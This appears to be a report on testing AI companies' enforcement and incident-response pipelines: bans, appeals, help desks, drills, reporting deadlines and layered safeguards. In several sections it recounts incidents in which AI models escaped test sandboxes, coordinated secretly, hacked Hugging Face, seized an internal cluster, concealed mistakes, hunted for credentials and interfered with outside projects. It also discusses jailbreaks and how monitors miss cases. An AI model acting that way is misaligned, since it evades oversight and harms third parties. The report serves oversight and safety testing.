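Some of the omissions make bans look less useful than they are. The hypothetical developer reports the worst cases to the police, and an arrest ends an attempt, but the model includes only a delay. A ban may also scare off a person who could easily have returned. Clymer and colleagues admit that some of their assumptions are false and call their model a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters". They argue that it is generally still more helpful than having no model, which is fair as long as the company publishes a range. In the example, bans would prevent between 0.1 and 1 attacks a year, depending on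 how persistent people are.

A company could narrow the range with its own data. It could randomize the length of suspensions for minor violations, for example between one day and two weeks, and count how many people come back and break the same rule. People planning mass murder may well be more persistent than people who generate spam, so the results would probably overstate how well delay deters them. But if longer suspensions didn't deter even spammers, the company would have good reason to doubt that bans deter people with more serious plans.

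### Applicants who don't exist

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, has spent years testing identity checks by applying for things under invented names. GAO's *Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act* (2025) describes its latest test of the federal marketplace for subsidized health insurance. In October 2024, GAO applied for coverage for four fictitious people, two through the website and two through insurance brokers. The marketplace approved all four and paid insurers about $2,350 a month for them.

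GAO then sought coverage for 20 fictitious people for 2025, including the original four. It dropped one application because the broker stopped responding, possibly out of suspicion. The marketplace approved the other 19 and later canceled one of them. In September 2025 it was still paying over $10,000 a month for the remaining 18. Excluding the dropped application, the controls caught one of 19, and the 95% interval for the catch rate is about 0.1% to 26%. GAO warns that the results are preliminary and can't be generalized to all enrollees, since it chose the cases itself. But an earlier test had a similar result. For 2014, GAO got coverage for 11 of 12 invented applicants.

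GAO's account is most useful to anyone testing a pipeline because it follows each application through every stage. The marketplace's software flagged details of several applicants as unverified, but the applications still went through. In one case the marketplace sent a notice that it had verified a detail from the applicant's documents, although GAO had sent none for that purpose. A test of the software alone would have counted some of these cases as successes, and an auditor who read only the files would have found a completed check.

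GAO has tested licenses for radioactive materials in the same way. In 2007 it got one from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for a company that, according to World Nuclear News, existed only on paper. For GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2016), investigators set up three fictitious companies and applied to three licensing offices, one run by the NRC and two by states. Officials visited each site. Two offices refused a license and the third granted one. GAO then secured commitments to buy enough material to be attractive for a "dirty bomb", which spreads radioactivity with ordinary explosives.

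White (2016) explained on the NRC's blog that staff at the third office had not completed all the required steps, while the two offices that refused had. GAO wrote that the official had accepted the company's assurances without examining key aspects of the business. By either account, the written procedure was good enough to stop an invented company when staff followed it. One failure in three gives a 95% interval from about 1% to 91%, so the test provides almost no information about how often such failures occur. Comparing the three offices still showed that the NRC had to change how staff applied the procedure.

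A later test, for GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022), targeted the next hand-off. Investigators used forged licenses to order radioactive material from sellers instead of applying to a regulator. According to NRC's *Response to the 2022 GAO Audit and Investigation*, GAO set up five shell companies. Two orders succeeded, and a third failed because the license was recognizably fraudulent. Better checks by the licensing offices would therefore not have prevented the two sales. The investigators refused the shipments on delivery, so the material went straight back. An AI company can stop a test at a similar point by letting a tester open a forbidden account and closing it before the tester asks for anything dangerous.

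### Is the new user an old one?

GAO's failure rates don't transfer to AI accounts. Its applicants sought a subsidy or a license, both of which require proof of eligibility, while many chatbots let people open an account with little more than an email address. GAO also tested whether agencies detect invented applicants, whereas an AI company enforcing a ban has to recognize a returning user, who can be a real person and pass an identity check honestly.

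A test for AI accounts therefore needs testers who try to return after a ban. Suppose the control team bans 40 testers for invented violations, and each then tries to come back. Another 40 testers are innocent newcomers who each share a home or a computer with a banned tester. If the company stops 30 of the 40 returning testers, its catch rate is 75%, with an interval from about 59% to 87%. If it also blocks six of the newcomers, it has wrongly blocked 15% of them. The time to detection matters too, because a returning user whom the company catches after an hour has had much less help from the AI than one it catches after a month.

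The test gets more complicated when users reach the model through another company's app. OpenAI advises developers to send a "safety identifier" with each request, a code that stands for one user without revealing who it is. OpenAI can then block that user instead of the whole app. The block works only if the app's maker stops the person from opening a new account, because OpenAI sees only the code. Identifiers are optional, but if an app doesn't send them and dangerous requests continue after a warning, usually for seven days, OpenAI cuts off the whole app, including its innocent users. A tester should follow a banned user through both companies and record whether the app's maker read the warning.

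### The help desk

Identity checks at sign-up don't help much if a stranger can take over an existing account by contacting customer service. In *An Empirical Study of Wireless Carrier Authentication for SIM Swaps*, Lee, Kaiser and colleagues tested how five American prepaid phone companies check a caller's identity before moving a phone number to a new SIM card. A criminal who gets a number moved receives the victim's calls and text messages, including the login codes that many websites send.

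*Study finds five major US carriers vulnerable to SIM-swapping tactics* (Engadget, 2020) reports that researchers opened ten accounts with each carrier, so they put nobody else's number at risk. All five carriers relied on insecure checks, and about four-fifths of the attempts succeeded, according to *Four-fifths of SIM-swap fraud attempts successful* (Computer Weekly). Forty successes in 50 would give a 95% interval from 66% to 90%. That range describes only these five carriers at the time of the study, because ten attempts against one company's procedure are not independent evidence about the industry. An AI company's help desk may be better or worse.

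Someone who takes over a chatbot account can read its past conversations, which may include things the owner has told nobody else. A banned user can also use a stolen account to continue with a clean record. If the company then bans the account for what the intruder typed, the owner loses access too.

Account takeovers can also make bans less effective. If opening a new account takes three days but the help desk hands over an existing one in an hour, four bans delay an attacker by four hours instead of 12 days. Testers should time the quickest route back in, even if it runs through a department that doesn't handle enforcement.

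To test a help desk, the control team creates accounts, and testers contact customer service about them at different times of day. Half the testers play strangers, and half play owners who have lost access, who serve as harmless controls. Suppose staff refuse 38 of 40 strangers and 14 of 40 owners. If real callers include 1,000 owners for every thief, the desk turns away about 370 owners for each thief it stops. The company could keep the protection and do less harm by offering refused owners a slower way to prove who they are.

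### Innocent people who lose access

Testing with only fictitious applicants pushes an organization toward stricter checks, because it can't reveal real people who were wrongly rejected. *After Booting 760K People From ACA Plans* (Appleby, 2026) describes what happened when the health insurance marketplace got stricter. The Trump administration canceled coverage for 760,000 people, citing fraud and improper enrollment. Insurance industry sources said the government had since reinstated a small number who should have kept their coverage. Some policy experts suspect that others lost theirs because they didn't open a letter or answer a phone call. Supporters call the sweep long overdue, and they have a reasonable case, given GAO's results.

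The small number of reinstatements is weak evidence that the cancellations were accurate. People may not find out they are uninsured until they need a doctor, so more mistakes could emerge over the following months. A banned chatbot user normally finds out at the next login, but someone who uses the service twice a year could miss an appeal deadline.

Anthropic's figures show what a company can and can't learn from appeals. The 2026 figures come from Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), and the earlier ones come from Anthropic (2025) and a later Anthropic report.

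| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Between the last two periods, bans and appeals both grew nearly eightfold, while overturned bans grew about 25-fold. Anthropic may have been making more mistakes, or its staff may have become better at recognizing them. The mix of bans may also have changed, since the company closes accounts for reasons as different as making dangerous requests and signing up from an unsupported country.

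The number of innocent people among the 11.4 million is very uncertain. If only those who won their appeals were innocent, there were 42,000. If unappealed bans were wrong as often as Anthropic found appealed ones to be, there were about 1.2 million. The true figure is probably much closer to the low end, because people who know they broke the rules have little reason to appeal, and many of the accounts may have belonged to spammers with thousands of others. But some innocent people switch to another chatbot instead of appealing. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) lists 690,000 bans and 35,000 appeals for the first half of 2025, or about one appeal for every 20 bans. In the other periods, the rate was closer to one in 30.

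The appeal process can also exclude people. According to Anthropic's support page, users must log in with the banned account to reach the appeal form. This makes sense as a way to keep strangers from appealing on someone else's behalf, but a user whose account was stolen and then banned has to recover it before appealing. If the help desk fails to restore access, that user may be unable to appeal.

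### Testing appeals with seeded bans

A company can measure how well it handles appeals by banning testers it knows to be innocent. The control team sets up 50 accounts with harmless histories that look bad at a glance, such as those of a toxicology teacher and a novelist who writes about kidnappings. The team bans them with the same notice that real users get. It also sets up and bans 50 accounts that clearly broke the rules, and the testers behind these appeal with a plausible excuse. The staff who decide appeals are not told about the test in advance.

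Suppose the company restores 30 of the 50 innocent accounts and one of the 50 guilty ones. It now knows that it rejects about 40% of justified appeals. It could not have learned this from its real caseload, because nobody knows which of those appeals are justified.

If Anthropic's staff decided appeals at these rates, the 42,000 overturned bans would imply that about 59,000 of the 398,000 people who appealed were innocent. About 35,000 of them would have got their accounts back, along with 7,000 guilty users, and about 24,000 innocent people would have lost their appeals. This estimate is very uncertain because one guilty account restored out of 50 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 11%. At 11%, restored guilty accounts could explain all 42,000 reversals without a single wrongful ban. The company would need several hundred guilty test cases to resolve this uncertainty,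 which is a good reason to run such tests continuously at a low rate.

The testers should record delays and reasons as well as decisions. Anthropic received about 2,200 appeals a day in the first half of 2026. Spending ten minutes on each would take about 64 people working 40 hours a week. If a company has only ten people to do this, most appeals will get less than two minutes or be decided by software, and the staff may simply confirm the first reviewer's decision. The control team can check for this by showing the first reviewer's conclusion to only half the appeal staff. If the staff who see it restore 40% of innocent accounts and the others restore 70%, the appeal mostly repeats the original decision.

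Seeded appeals can't identify innocent users who never appeal. To find them, experienced staff could reread a random sample of uncontested bans. If ten out of 500 were wrong, the error rate would be 2%, or about 220,000 people at the scale of Anthropic's bans in early 2026. The company could then restore the ten accounts and look for the rules or classifiers that led to those bans, which would help far more people than waiting for each one to complain.

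Finally, the testers should log in to every restored account to check that it works. Winning an appeal doesn't help a user if the company can't reverse the ban. OpenAI, for example, tells developers that it currently cannot unblock an individual safety identifier. An app's maker might restore a wrongly blocked customer's access by issuing a new identifier, but to OpenAI that could look like a banned user returning under a new name.

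## Is the organization ready for an incident?

Bans and appeals deal with one account at a time, but an incident can involve every user at once, or people who have never used the service. An organization is ready if its staff notice the problem, put someone in charge and limit the harm in time. A written plan is weak evidence of readiness. OpenAI had one in July 2026, when its models broke into Hugging Face's systems. Responders began stopping the test runs within six hours of an alert, but a team at OpenAI had seen early signs nearly eight weeks before.

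### What counts as an incident?

The standard American guidance on incident response comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In its older model, a separate team prepared for incidents, handled each one in a day or two, and then reviewed it to improve preparation for the next. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) replaced that model because incidents have become frequent and recovery often takes weeks or months. In the new model, three functions (govern, identify and protect) continue all year and cover policy, knowledge of the risks and safeguards. The other three (detect, respond and recover) deal with the incident itself. Staff should often share lessons as soon as they learn them, even if recovery is still under way.

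The definition of an incident fits AI less well because it centers on threats to information and computer systems, though it also covers violations of security and acceptable use policies. If a chatbot tells a user how to make a poison, nobody has broken into a system and no data is missing. Staff may therefore disagree about whether this is an incident and which team should handle it.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes separate plans for AI safety and cybersecurity incidents. The Hugging Face incident could have fallen under either. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company first understood it mainly as a security issue and later as a case of misalignment, in which models act in ways their developers did not intend. A tester can check for a gap between two such plans by sending both teams the same ambiguous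 event and seeing whether either takes it on.

The safety plan says an incident can come to light through routes such as automated monitoring, employees, support tickets, regulators and the press. Staff then decide whether it qualifies as an incident, rate its severity, investigate, contain it and work out whether the law requires a report. A tester can send similar invented incidents through each route and compare the delays. If a monitoring alert reaches the response team in ten minutes and a support ticket takes three days, the company is ready only for incidents that its software detects. Allan Brooks's three emails to OpenAI's support desk suggest that the support route is worth testing.

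### Tabletop exercises, live drills and unannounced tests

A tabletop exercise is the cheapest way to find out whether people agree on who does what. In June 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ran the federal government's first tabletop exercise with private companies on AI security incidents. More than 50 AI experts spent four hours at a Microsoft office in Virginia working through an invented attack on a system that used AI. CISA has since held another exercise, according to its *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, and planned to put the lessons into a playbook on how companies and agencies should work together.

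A tabletop exercise can reveal that two companies each expect the other to warn customers, but not that the phone number in the playbook is out of date, because nobody dials it. A live drill can reveal the wrong number, but staff know the drill is coming, so it doesn't show whether anyone would look at an alert on a Sunday morning. Finding that out takes an unannounced test, with a control team ready to stop it.

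Five measures cover most of what a company needs to know:

| Measure | Clock starts when | Clock stops when | Best measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to notice | Evidence first reaches the company | Someone recognizes a possible incident | An unannounced test |
| Time to assign an owner | Someone recognizes a possible incident | One named person accepts responsibility | An unannounced test |
| Time to decide | The owner takes over | The owner records a decision and a reason | A live drill |
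| Time to restrict access | The owner decides | A tester confirms that every route to the model is restricted | A live drill |
| Time to notify | Someone recognizes a possible incident | The recipient confirms receipt | A live drill with stand-in recipients |

The stopping points need to be this precise because each has an easier substitute that looks almost the same. Posting an alert in a group chat with 40 members doesn't assign the incident to anyone, and switching on a block doesn't prove that it works.

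In a December 2023 policy, OpenAI pledged to hold safety drills and create a fast track for emergencies, according to AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*. Outsiders could learn more from the response times in one such drill than from the pledge.

### A safeguard fails on a Saturday

Suppose an AI company wants to rehearse a public failure of its chatbot's safeguards. The organizers write a series of messages and release them at set times over a weekend:

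| Time | What staff learn | What the organizers watch |
|---|---|---|
| Saturday 18:00 | A stranger posts a video in which the chatbot seems to explain how to make a poison, and two users forward it to customer support | Whether anyone reads the support inbox at weekends |
| 19:00 | The video is spreading, and the security and safety teams have both heard about it | Whether one person takes charge |
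| 20:00 | An engineer tries the method five times, and the chatbot refuses every time | Whether staff conclude that the video is fake |
| 21:00 | The only quick fix blocks all questions about poisons, and one customer is a poison helpline whose nurses use the model | Who decides, and whether anyone calls the helpline |
| 22:00 | The block is on, but an older version of the app still answers | Whether anyone checked the older version |
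| Sunday 02:00 | Logs show that 30 accounts tried the method and four got full answers | Whether reviewers receive the four accounts that night |
| 09:00 | A reporter asks how many people have the recipe | Whether the reply goes beyond the evidence |
| 18:00 | The owner goes home and a colleague takes over | Whether the colleague can explain every open decision |

The hardest decision comes at 21:00, when nobody knows whether the method works. Staff need only a rough probability that it does, though under pressure they tend to argue about whether the video is real. Suppose that shutting down the whole model would do customers 100 units of harm an hour, while blocking questions about poisons would do five. If the method works, leaving the model as it is does 50 units of harm an hour, and the block prevents 80% of that, or 40 units. The block is then worthwhile if the chance that the method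 works is above 5/40, or 12.5%. A full shutdown would do more harm than it could prevent, even if the method certainly worked.

Now suppose that staff put the chance at 40% before the engineer's five attempts. A method that works one time in five, like the unreliable bypass in the bug bounty example, has a 33% chance of failing all five. By Bayes' rule, the failures lower the chance only from 40% to 18%, so the owner should turn on the block. After 14 failures the chance is below 3%, and the owner can lift the block. An owner who treated the first five refusals as proof would have left the method available. The decision would be easier still if the software allowed the owner to exempt the helpline from the block, and staff can use a drill to check whether it does.

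These figures are invented, and real staff would have to guess at most of them. But the company can agree on rough values in advance, at a tabletop exercise, without sales managers pressing them about a lost customer.

Suppose the staff in the drill take 70 minutes to notice the video, 95 to agree on who is in charge, 20 to decide what to do and 15 to switch on a block that works. Faster engineering would save little time, since almost half of the 200 minutes was spent finding someone to take charge. But one drill gives only one value for each measure. Even if staff meet a target in five drills out of five, the 95% interval for their true success rate runs from 48% to 100%. The company can't run 50 weekend drills a year, but it can page the on-call staff at random times every week and count how many answer. Engineers can apply the block only to test accounts to avoid disrupting the real helpline.

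### OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face incident

The best public record of a real response in 2026 comes from OpenAI itself, in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report. The models were taking an internal cybersecurity test that was supposed to keep them off the internet. The table leaves out most of what they did and follows the people:

| Date in 2026 | What staff knew or did |
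|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw models exchanging messages and reaching the internet during training, neither of which OpenAI had allowed |
| July 5 | After an outage, responders noticed unusual activity on a server that stores software packages, and opened a security incident |
| July 6 | They brought a rebuilt server online, and the cybersecurity tests later resumed |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced that an unknown attacker had broken in |
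| July 17 | OpenAI, a customer of Hugging Face, asked whether its own data was safe |
| July 19, 12:03 UTC | A monitoring tool raised an alert about the use of credentials on the server |
| July 19, 17:37 UTC | Responders began stopping the test runs |
| July 20 | They connected their investigation with the break-in and told Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI announced that its models were responsible |

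The July 5 response shows that a good response time can be misleading. According to OpenAI's technical report, responders had a rebuilt server running about five and a half hours after the incident opened. They had removed a known weakness, and the rebuild happened to erase the models' messages. But the leaders of the response did not know what the team had seen in May, so they did not realize that the models had been using the server to coordinate. Less than two days after the rebuild, the models were back on the internet.

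A drill can test for a lost hand-off between two teams by giving one team half of the evidence in week one and the other team the rest in week six. The organizers then measure how long it takes anyone to combine the two halves.

OpenAI says that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signs should have triggered a faster response. But nobody had to predict an attack to report that models were using the internet without permission.

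The July 19 alert came at 5:03 on a Sunday morning in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based. No one began stopping the runs for another five and a half hours, and in that time the models gained control of an internal research cluster. Fully restricting access took ten days. OpenAI reported that all work with that family of models was shut down by July 23, but then found one more version still running and shut it down on July 29. A drill that measured only the time until the first run ended would have recorded hours and missed most of the response.

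Hugging Face had noticed the intrusion without OpenAI's help. It reported an attack by an autonomous AI agent to the police without knowing whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. When the two companies spoke on July 17, each had part of the explanation, but OpenAI was asking only about its own data. The companies made the connection three days later, when OpenAI's responders found stolen Hugging Face credentials among the models' files and Hugging Face confirmed it had already replaced two of the credentials. An exercise should therefore include a phone call from an outsider who has been attacked and doesn't know by whom. Staff pass if they check their own systems before answering.

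OpenAI has since changed its rules so that responders should pause the activity behind the most severe alerts if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Responders who are unsure should now stop the work instead of letting it continue. If the July 19 alert had been rated among the most severe, the runs would have stopped by about 12:33 UTC, five hours earlier than they did. But the alert concerned unusual use of credentials and might have received a lower rating.

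The rule can also stop experiments needlessly. If a company gets ten severe alerts a week, nine of them false, and responders can't clear a third of the false ones in time, they will stop three experiments a week over false alarms. Researchers may then press for a narrower definition of "severe", and the rule would cover fewer and fewer alerts. Testers can watch for this by sending the same simulated alert every few months and recording its severity rating.

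OpenAI also plans to specify which teams must respond, who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. Restart approval matters because the July 5 response failed partly at the restart. A drill normally ends when staff contain the problem, so it doesn't test whether anyone will say it is too early to resume. The organizers could extend the drill by a day and have a manager ask to resume the tests before anyone has explained the outage.

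The claim about better monitoring needs more caution. OpenAI says that its current software for reading models' written reasoning would have caught the activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach. It was not running such software on these tests at the time. During the investigation, it also used hindsight to make its monitors better at recognizing the kinds of behavior involved, so the result may overstate how well the software would do with a new kind of incident. The page would also have helped only if somebody had answered it and acted. A stronger test would play the records of a different incident through the live system without warning the people on call.

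After several incidents with another model, OpenAI paused internal use of the model, built tests from what had gone wrong, and found that improvement on those tests led to safer behavior in real use. The records of those incidents could also be used to test the staff.

No outside group has published a comparable study of how OpenAI's staff handled the case. METR and Redwood Research, two independent research groups, wrote a 91-page analysis, but OpenAI asked them to look only at July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That week covers the break-in but not the warning in May, the repair on July 5 or the alert on July 19, which matter most for judging the organization.

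### How quickly does the public find out?

A company can contain an incident well and still not disclose it. On September 4, 2026, outside researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's models had left about 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Its leaders had known for weeks, according to a Reuters report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

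One possible reason is that no rule clearly required disclosure. The Next Web points out that the EU code of practice, which OpenAI signed, sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, and that a wiki full of machine-written posts doesn't fit either category well. Staff who follow a form are likely to overlook events it doesn't cover.

OpenAI published its own rules on September 16, along with reports on six more incidents. In these, models had concealed mistakes, looked for credentials they were not supposed to have or uploaded files without permission, among other things. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe the procedure. Any employee can flag a suspected case, and the safety and alignment teams put it on one of three tracks:

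| Track | Target for publication |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Six business days |
| Minor investigation | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation, mostly complex cases involving other organizations | No fixed number of days |

OpenAI may publish an initial notice before an investigation ends, though legal and security obligations can delay the details. The Hugging Face break-in would presumably have gone on the slowest track, which has no fixed target, because it involved other organizations. OpenAI announced it two days after the alert, so the lack of a target doesn't have to mean a long wait. But Hugging Face had already made the attack public by then, and OpenAI would have found it hard to stay silent.

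The targets also don't cover the time before someone flags a case. Fried and Sabin date the earliest of the six incidents to October 2025, about 11 months before publication. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes all six as behavior the company observed in the last six months. Both can be true if staff discovered the October incident long after it happened. In that case, a publication target would have removed only a small part of the delay.

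Employees who think the company should disclose an incident can appeal to senior leadership if the reviewers overrule them. The appeal helps if a cautious middle manager is blocking disclosure. It would have done little in the wiki case if, as Reuters reported, the leaders already knew. Testers could ask an employee to flag an invented incident that fits no category and count the days until it is assigned to a track. To test the appeal as well, the reviewers would have to reject an incident that clearly should be disclosed, and a board member would have to be among the few people who know about the test.

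OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing rules that no law required. Other AI companies have followed it in admitting problems, and ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety since the attack on Hugging Face* (2026) lists incidents they have disclosed since July. The number of disclosures is a poor measure of safety, because a company that searches thoroughly for problems and reports them all will seem less safe than one that doesn't look.

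### The UK AI Security Institute's July test

Organizations that test AI can have incidents too. In July 2026, while the UK AI Security Institute was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, the model interfered with a real software project run by people who had no part in the test. The institute was running the model with internet access and without its cyber safeguards. It says no harm resulted.

After the incident, the institute replayed the scenario and changed some of the conditions to see what had influenced the model. It published this work in October 2026 as *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Anthropic published its own assessment the same month and called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Having accounts from both the tester and the developer makes it easier to notice if either leaves something out.

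A replay can show what a model did, but not whether a person could have stopped it sooner. To determine that, investigators also need records of the staff's response, including when the log first showed contact with a real project and when someone first read that entry. Before the test, the institute could have held a rehearsal using a harmless dummy site on the open internet. If the model's software reached the site, an alarm should have gone off, and the institute could have timed how long its staff took to cut the connection. Staff should also practice contacting the owner of an affected project, who may be a volunteer in another time zone with no security team.

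### Is one month fast enough?

Some incidents develop slowly enough for a company to spend weeks fixing them. The hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues' safety case promises to correct a dangerous deployment within one month. If tests predict that the risk will pass an agreed limit, the developer improves the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricts access. Clymer and colleagues call the month arbitrary, but they check it against a simulation.

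The simulation starts many attempts to cause large-scale harm at random times. At a chosen moment, someone finds a universal jailbreak, a method that gets the model to answer any request, and the safeguards permanently stop working. The risk takes time to rise because the attackers still have weeks of work to do. In the published example, the risk passes the limit after three months. A developer who acts within one month therefore has two months to spare, even if the only defense is restricting access to the model.

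The size of that margin depends on when the month begins. In the main argument, the developer has a month after identifying the growing risk, but in a footnote the month includes the time needed to notice the risk as well as reduce it. At OpenAI, 54 days passed between May 26, when a model first got onto the internet, and the alert of July 19. A developer that took as long to notice a jailbreak and then used its full month would finish on day 84, with less than a week left. The OpenAI incident was very different from a jailbreak, but a company that measures only its repair time could use up most of the margin without knowing it.

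The three-month figure also depends on the assumption that a jailbreak doesn't change how many people make an attempt. A widely shared method could attract more people. If the extra risk rose steadily but three times as fast, it would pass the limit after one month instead of three, leaving the developer no margin.

The argument fails if the harm can be done quickly. Suppose that 100 attempts a year begin at even intervals and that the developer fixes a jailbreak 30 days after it appears. If an attempt takes 60 days, nobody who starts after the jailbreak appears can finish before the fix, although some who started earlier might. If an attempt takes three days, about seven attempts can start in the first 27 days and finish before the fix. To keep that number below one, the developer would have to notice and fix the jailbreak within about six and a half days of its appearance. Clymer and colleagues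 accept that a month is too slow in such cases and leave them as an open question.

They recommend running drills before release, so that the developer can be confident of fixing new weaknesses within the planned time. The developer could take a real weakness that its own testers have found and kept private, give it to the staff as if it had just appeared online, and time the full repair, including retraining the filters, checking that they don't block harmless questions, and updating every product that uses the model. If the repair takes 40 days, the developer learns before release that it can't promise one within a month. For harms that happen too fast for any repair, the developer should time the emergency restriction instead.

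### Testing the legal deadlines

Two American states have also set deadlines. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour limit, effective January 1, 2027. OpenAI's governance framework commits the company to reporting "within the required deadlines" but doesn't list them. That makes sense in a document that covers several laws, but the person on call needs to know the specific deadlines.

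Meeting a deadline depends heavily on when the clock starts. The dates of the Hugging Face case show how much, whether or not either law would have covered it. OpenAI went public on July 21, which serves here as the date of the report:

| If the clock started with | 72 hours ended | 15 days ended | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first sign in late May (counted from May 26) | May 29 | June 10 | Late for both |
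| The security incident opened on July 5 | July 8 | July 20 | Late for both, by one day for the longer one |
| The alert on July 19 | July 22 | August 3 | In time for both |

The second row is harsh because the models didn't break into Hugging Face until July 11, and there was much less to report on July 5. But a regulator could reasonably ask why the company didn't know more by then. Lawyers should decide in advance what starts the countdown to each reporting deadline, and staff should record when they first saw evidence, when they first suspected an incident and when they confirmed it.

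A company can meet OpenAI's voluntary targets and still miss legal deadlines. If staff flag a case on a Saturday, six business days end nine days later, well past New York's 72-hour limit. Twelve business days end 17 days later, which is past California's limit too.

The Saturday scenario can test all of this with a few more messages. If staff recognize the incident at 19:10 on Saturday, the organizers set New York's reporting deadline at 19:10 on Tuesday. On Sunday evening, they give the lawyers an incomplete file and ask whether the law requires a report. The file lists four accounts that got full answers, no known victims, and a block with one confirmed gap. On Monday afternoon, the organizers add that one of the four users bought chemicals. The lawyers must then decide whether this changes their answer, while the engineers are busy and the owner is asleep.

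The finished report goes to a mailbox that the organizers control, so no state official receives a false alarm. A lawyer who took no part in the drill then marks every statement that the evidence available on Tuesday did not support. The organizers should score the report for accuracy and completeness as well as speed, because a team can meet a deadline by sending guesses or avoid errors by sending almost nothing. They should also start a second incident on Monday morning, because a team that has been up all weekend with one emergency may not notice another.

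## What do tests of the parts say about the whole?

A pipeline can do fairly well at every stage and still mishandle most serious cases. To see this, testers have to combine the results from each stage. The right method depends on whether a case needs every stage to work or only one.

### Stages in series

Suppose 1,000 conversations a year ought to end in a call to the police. Software flags 90% of them, and reviewers open 80% of the flagged ones in time. Reviewers judge 85% of those correctly, 70% of the correctly judged cases reach someone with the power to act, and that person does the right thing 90% of the time. The stages are in series, meaning that a case has to get through all of them, so the rates multiply:

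0.90 × 0.80 × 0.85 × 0.70 × 0.90 = 0.386

Only 39% of the cases end in the right action, although no stage succeeds less than 70% of the time.

| Stage | Success rate | Cases left | Cases lost here | Right outcomes if this stage were perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 90% | 900 | 100 | 43% |
| Timely review | 80% | 720 | 180 | 48% |
| Judgment | 85% | 612 | 108 | 45% |
| Escalation | 70% | 428 | 184 | 55% |
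| Action | 90% | 386 | 42 | 43% |

Raising escalation from 70% to 90% would bring the total to 50%, or about 110 more cases a year. Perfect detection software would add only about 43.

Multiplying the rates works only if each one is measured on cases that got through the earlier stages. Teams that test different stages separately can easily get this wrong. Software tends to flag the more explicit threats, so reviewers may do better on real flagged cases than on a test set that includes subtle ones. Investigators may do worse in practice than in tests if the testers gave them full conversations but their colleagues normally send them a summary.

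### Layers that miss the same cases

Some safeguards are redundant, so only one of them has to catch a case. Suppose two layers each catch 99% of easy cases and 60% of subtle ones, and half of all cases are subtle. Each layer misses 20.5% of cases overall. About 8% of cases get past both layers, because 16% of the subtle ones do (0.4 × 0.4) and hardly any of the easy ones do. Multiplying the overall miss rates (0.205 × 0.205) gives only about 4%, because it assumes the layers' misses are independent across all cases.

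The general formula is

P(both miss) = m₁m₂ + cov(m₁, m₂)

where m₁ and m₂ in the first term are the layers' average miss rates. The covariance measures how far the two layers struggle with the same cases. Here it is 0.038, nearly as large as the first term. A third layer of the same kind makes the independence assumption look even worse. It predicts that 0.9% of cases get past all three, while the true figure is 3.2%. An adversary who knows what the layers find hard will send only subtle cases, and then the overall averages are irrelevant.

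The same overlap helps when stages are in series, so that a case has to get through both. If the stages failed independently, 63% of cases would succeed, but 67% actually do, because the easy cases get through both. A company that ignores the overlap will therefore underestimate how often its chain of hand-offs succeeds and overestimate how well its backups work.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) gives enough figures to combine test results for the parts of a real system. ChatGPT Agent can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer, and OpenAI tested its protections against biological misuse. Its monitoring software, which OpenAI calls "two-tiered", uses a fast classifier to pick out content about biology and a slower reasoning model to examine only what the classifier passes on, so the second tier can't catch what the first misses. The classifier caught 96.0% of biology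 content, and the reasoning model caught 83.8% of the dangerous content in a set of hard examples. Multiplying the two rates gives about 80%, which is lower than the rate for either tier alone.

The real backup is the main model's own training. On the most challenging prompts from expert red teamers, the model gave safe answers 87.9% of the time and failed on the other 12.1%. About 2.4% of such prompts would get past both the model and the monitors if their misses were independent, and 12.1% would if the monitors missed every prompt on which the model failed. The published results can't narrow this range, because OpenAI measured each layer on a different set of prompts. The prompts were also deliberately hard, so neither figure describes ordinary use.

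The layers share at least one weakness, because OpenAI used a single taxonomy of biological threats to train the model, build the monitors and pick out accounts for human review. If the taxonomy leaves out a danger, all three layers may miss it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the company trains the model's refusals separately from its classifiers "to decorrelate our safeguards". This is a sensible way to make the layers less likely to fail together, but it can't fix a gap in the taxonomy they share. Testers can measure the overlap in failures by sending the same prompts to each layer separately and recording which ones every layer misses.

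### What end-to-end tests add

In a component test, the tester supplies the input, so the test can't show whether a real case would have reached that stage. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives an example from software. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested OpenAI's biological safeguards, from individual answers up to the finished product, and found configuration faults in the product that let malicious content in or out without triggering moderation. Even a perfect classifier could not have caught that content, because it never received it.

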